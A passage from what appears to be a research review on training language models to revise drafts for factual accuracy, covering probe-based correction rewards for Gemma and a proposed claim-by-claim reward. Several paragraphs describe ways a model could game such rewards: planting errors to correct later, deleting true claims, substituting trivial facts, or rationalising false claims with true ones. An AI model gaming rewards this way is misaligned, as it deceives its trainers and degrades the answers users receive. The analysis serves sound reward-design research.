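This method trains only the first draft. The checklist also can't include a fact that the original model never generates, so if none of the eight samples includes the fact that parliament met in Melbourne, an answer isn't penalized for omitting it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express facts it has already learned, not to learn new ones.

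### Training the revision itself

Rewriting can change facts even when that isn't its purpose. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), four models edited doctors' replies to make them more empathetic. Three of the models kept only 78% to 80% of the 934 original facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edited replies had no basis in the originals. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 92%, but it also did the scoring.

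In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an answer from a list of claims without adding or omitting any. They removed some claims from a list, had the model write an answer from the shorter list, and trained it to prefer whichever answer matched the list it was given. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 between the listed claims and those in the answer rose from 69.1% to 91.0%.

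They then used this model to write the final answer in a procedure like Chain-of-Verification, after Llama 3.3 70B had written the draft and checked its claims. On lists of people born in a given place, precision was 86.0%, compared with 65.9% when the untrained 8B model wrote the final answer. The training improved the rewriting, since the 70B model did the checking. They report only precision on this task, so the results don't show how many correct names the procedure lost.

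Prasad and colleagues came closer to rewarding individual changes. In their method, probes on Gemma's internal activity flag claims that are probably false. Each flagged claim goes back to Gemma in a separate prompt, and Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Other probes, trained to imitate Gemini's verdicts, score the result. The reward is up to 0.95 for a good correction, about 0.6 for a good withdrawal and zero for keeping the claim. Using probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

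Before training, Gemma defended 39.5% of the unsupported claims it reviewed, even though the prompt said that a grader had flagged them. The prompt also attributed the text to a student, so Gemma probably didn't defend the claims out of bias toward its own work. When Gemma tried to correct a claim, it succeeded only 14.7% of the time.

Training raised the share of caught errors that Gemma corrected on a single attempt from about 6% to 18%, and the share it properly withdrew from 15% to 38%. With the best of 32 attempts for each claim, the whole system reduced unsupported claims by 58%. The untrained model, with the same probes and one attempt, reduced them by about 31%. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from better first drafts and 13 from resolving errors. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which led to fewer errors in the rest of the answer.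 Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both.

Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, which is what a reward of zero for keeping a claim would encourage. The damage was limited because the probes wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer, while Gemma resolved about three errors per answer. The 58% figure already counts the lost true claims as errors. With a less accurate flagging system, the same reward could do much more harm.

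*CECOR* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train corrections, one claim at a time. Its reward is the sum of scores for the corrected claim's agreement with the evidence, similarity to the original and fluency. The similarity term discourages the model from replacing a false claim with an unrelated true one. But every claim in this stage of training is false, so the model isn't trained to leave true claims alone in this stage.

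No published method appears to reward a whole revision for what it did to every claim in the draft.

### What a claim-by-claim reward would need to count

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests of revision report both the newly supported claims and whether the supported content of the draft survived. A training reward would need the same information. One simple scheme values a true claim at 1, a missing claim at 0 and a false claim at −*v*, then rewards each change in value:

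| Change to a draft claim | Reward | With *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 1 + *v* | 2 |
| False claim deleted | *v* | 1 |
| Claim kept unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| True claim deleted | −1 | −1 |
| True claim made false | −(1 + *v*) | −2 |

When *v* is 1, the revision that deletes ten claims scores 5 − 5, or zero, and the one that corrects four claims scores 8. Deleting a claim is better than keeping it when its chance of being true is below *v* / (1 + *v*), which is 50% when *v* is 1 and 75% when *v* is 3. This threshold stays the same as the answer improves, unlike the threshold under a precision reward. The reward should apply only to the revision, so that the model doesn't gain by planting errors in its first answer and then correcting them.

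Counting true and false claims before and after the revision could give the same totals, but then a model could replace an important fact with a trivial one without penalty. The checker would have to match each claim in the draft with its counterpart in the revision and weight it by its importance to the question. It would also have to recognise claims that depend on each other. Suppose a draft places parliament in Canberra in 1920 and then describes the city's weather that year. Correcting the city makes the description irrelevant, so removing it shouldn't count as a loss.

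The reward needs a separate rule for claims that nobody can check. If it treats them as false, the model will learn to delete them, including the true ones. If it treats them as true, the model can replace risky statements with vague ones. Giving them a value of zero avoids both incentives, but the reward then neither encourages nor discourages warning readers that a claim is uncertain.

A single total reward for the whole answer would also reinforce bad changes along with good ones. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies each claim's reward only to the words of that claim. It does this within a single answer, but a reward for revisions could work the same way. The checker for such a reward would need to be very accurate, since even one that is right 95% of the time would mislabel about three of the 65 claims in a typical Gemma answer.

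New claims are the hardest to reward safely. A revision might keep the false claim that parliament met in Canberra in 1920 and support it with the true claim that the city was founded in 1913. A reward of 1 for each new true claim would reinforce this rationalisation. To prevent this, the checker would have to identify what each new claim is meant to support and give no credit to any that support a false claim.
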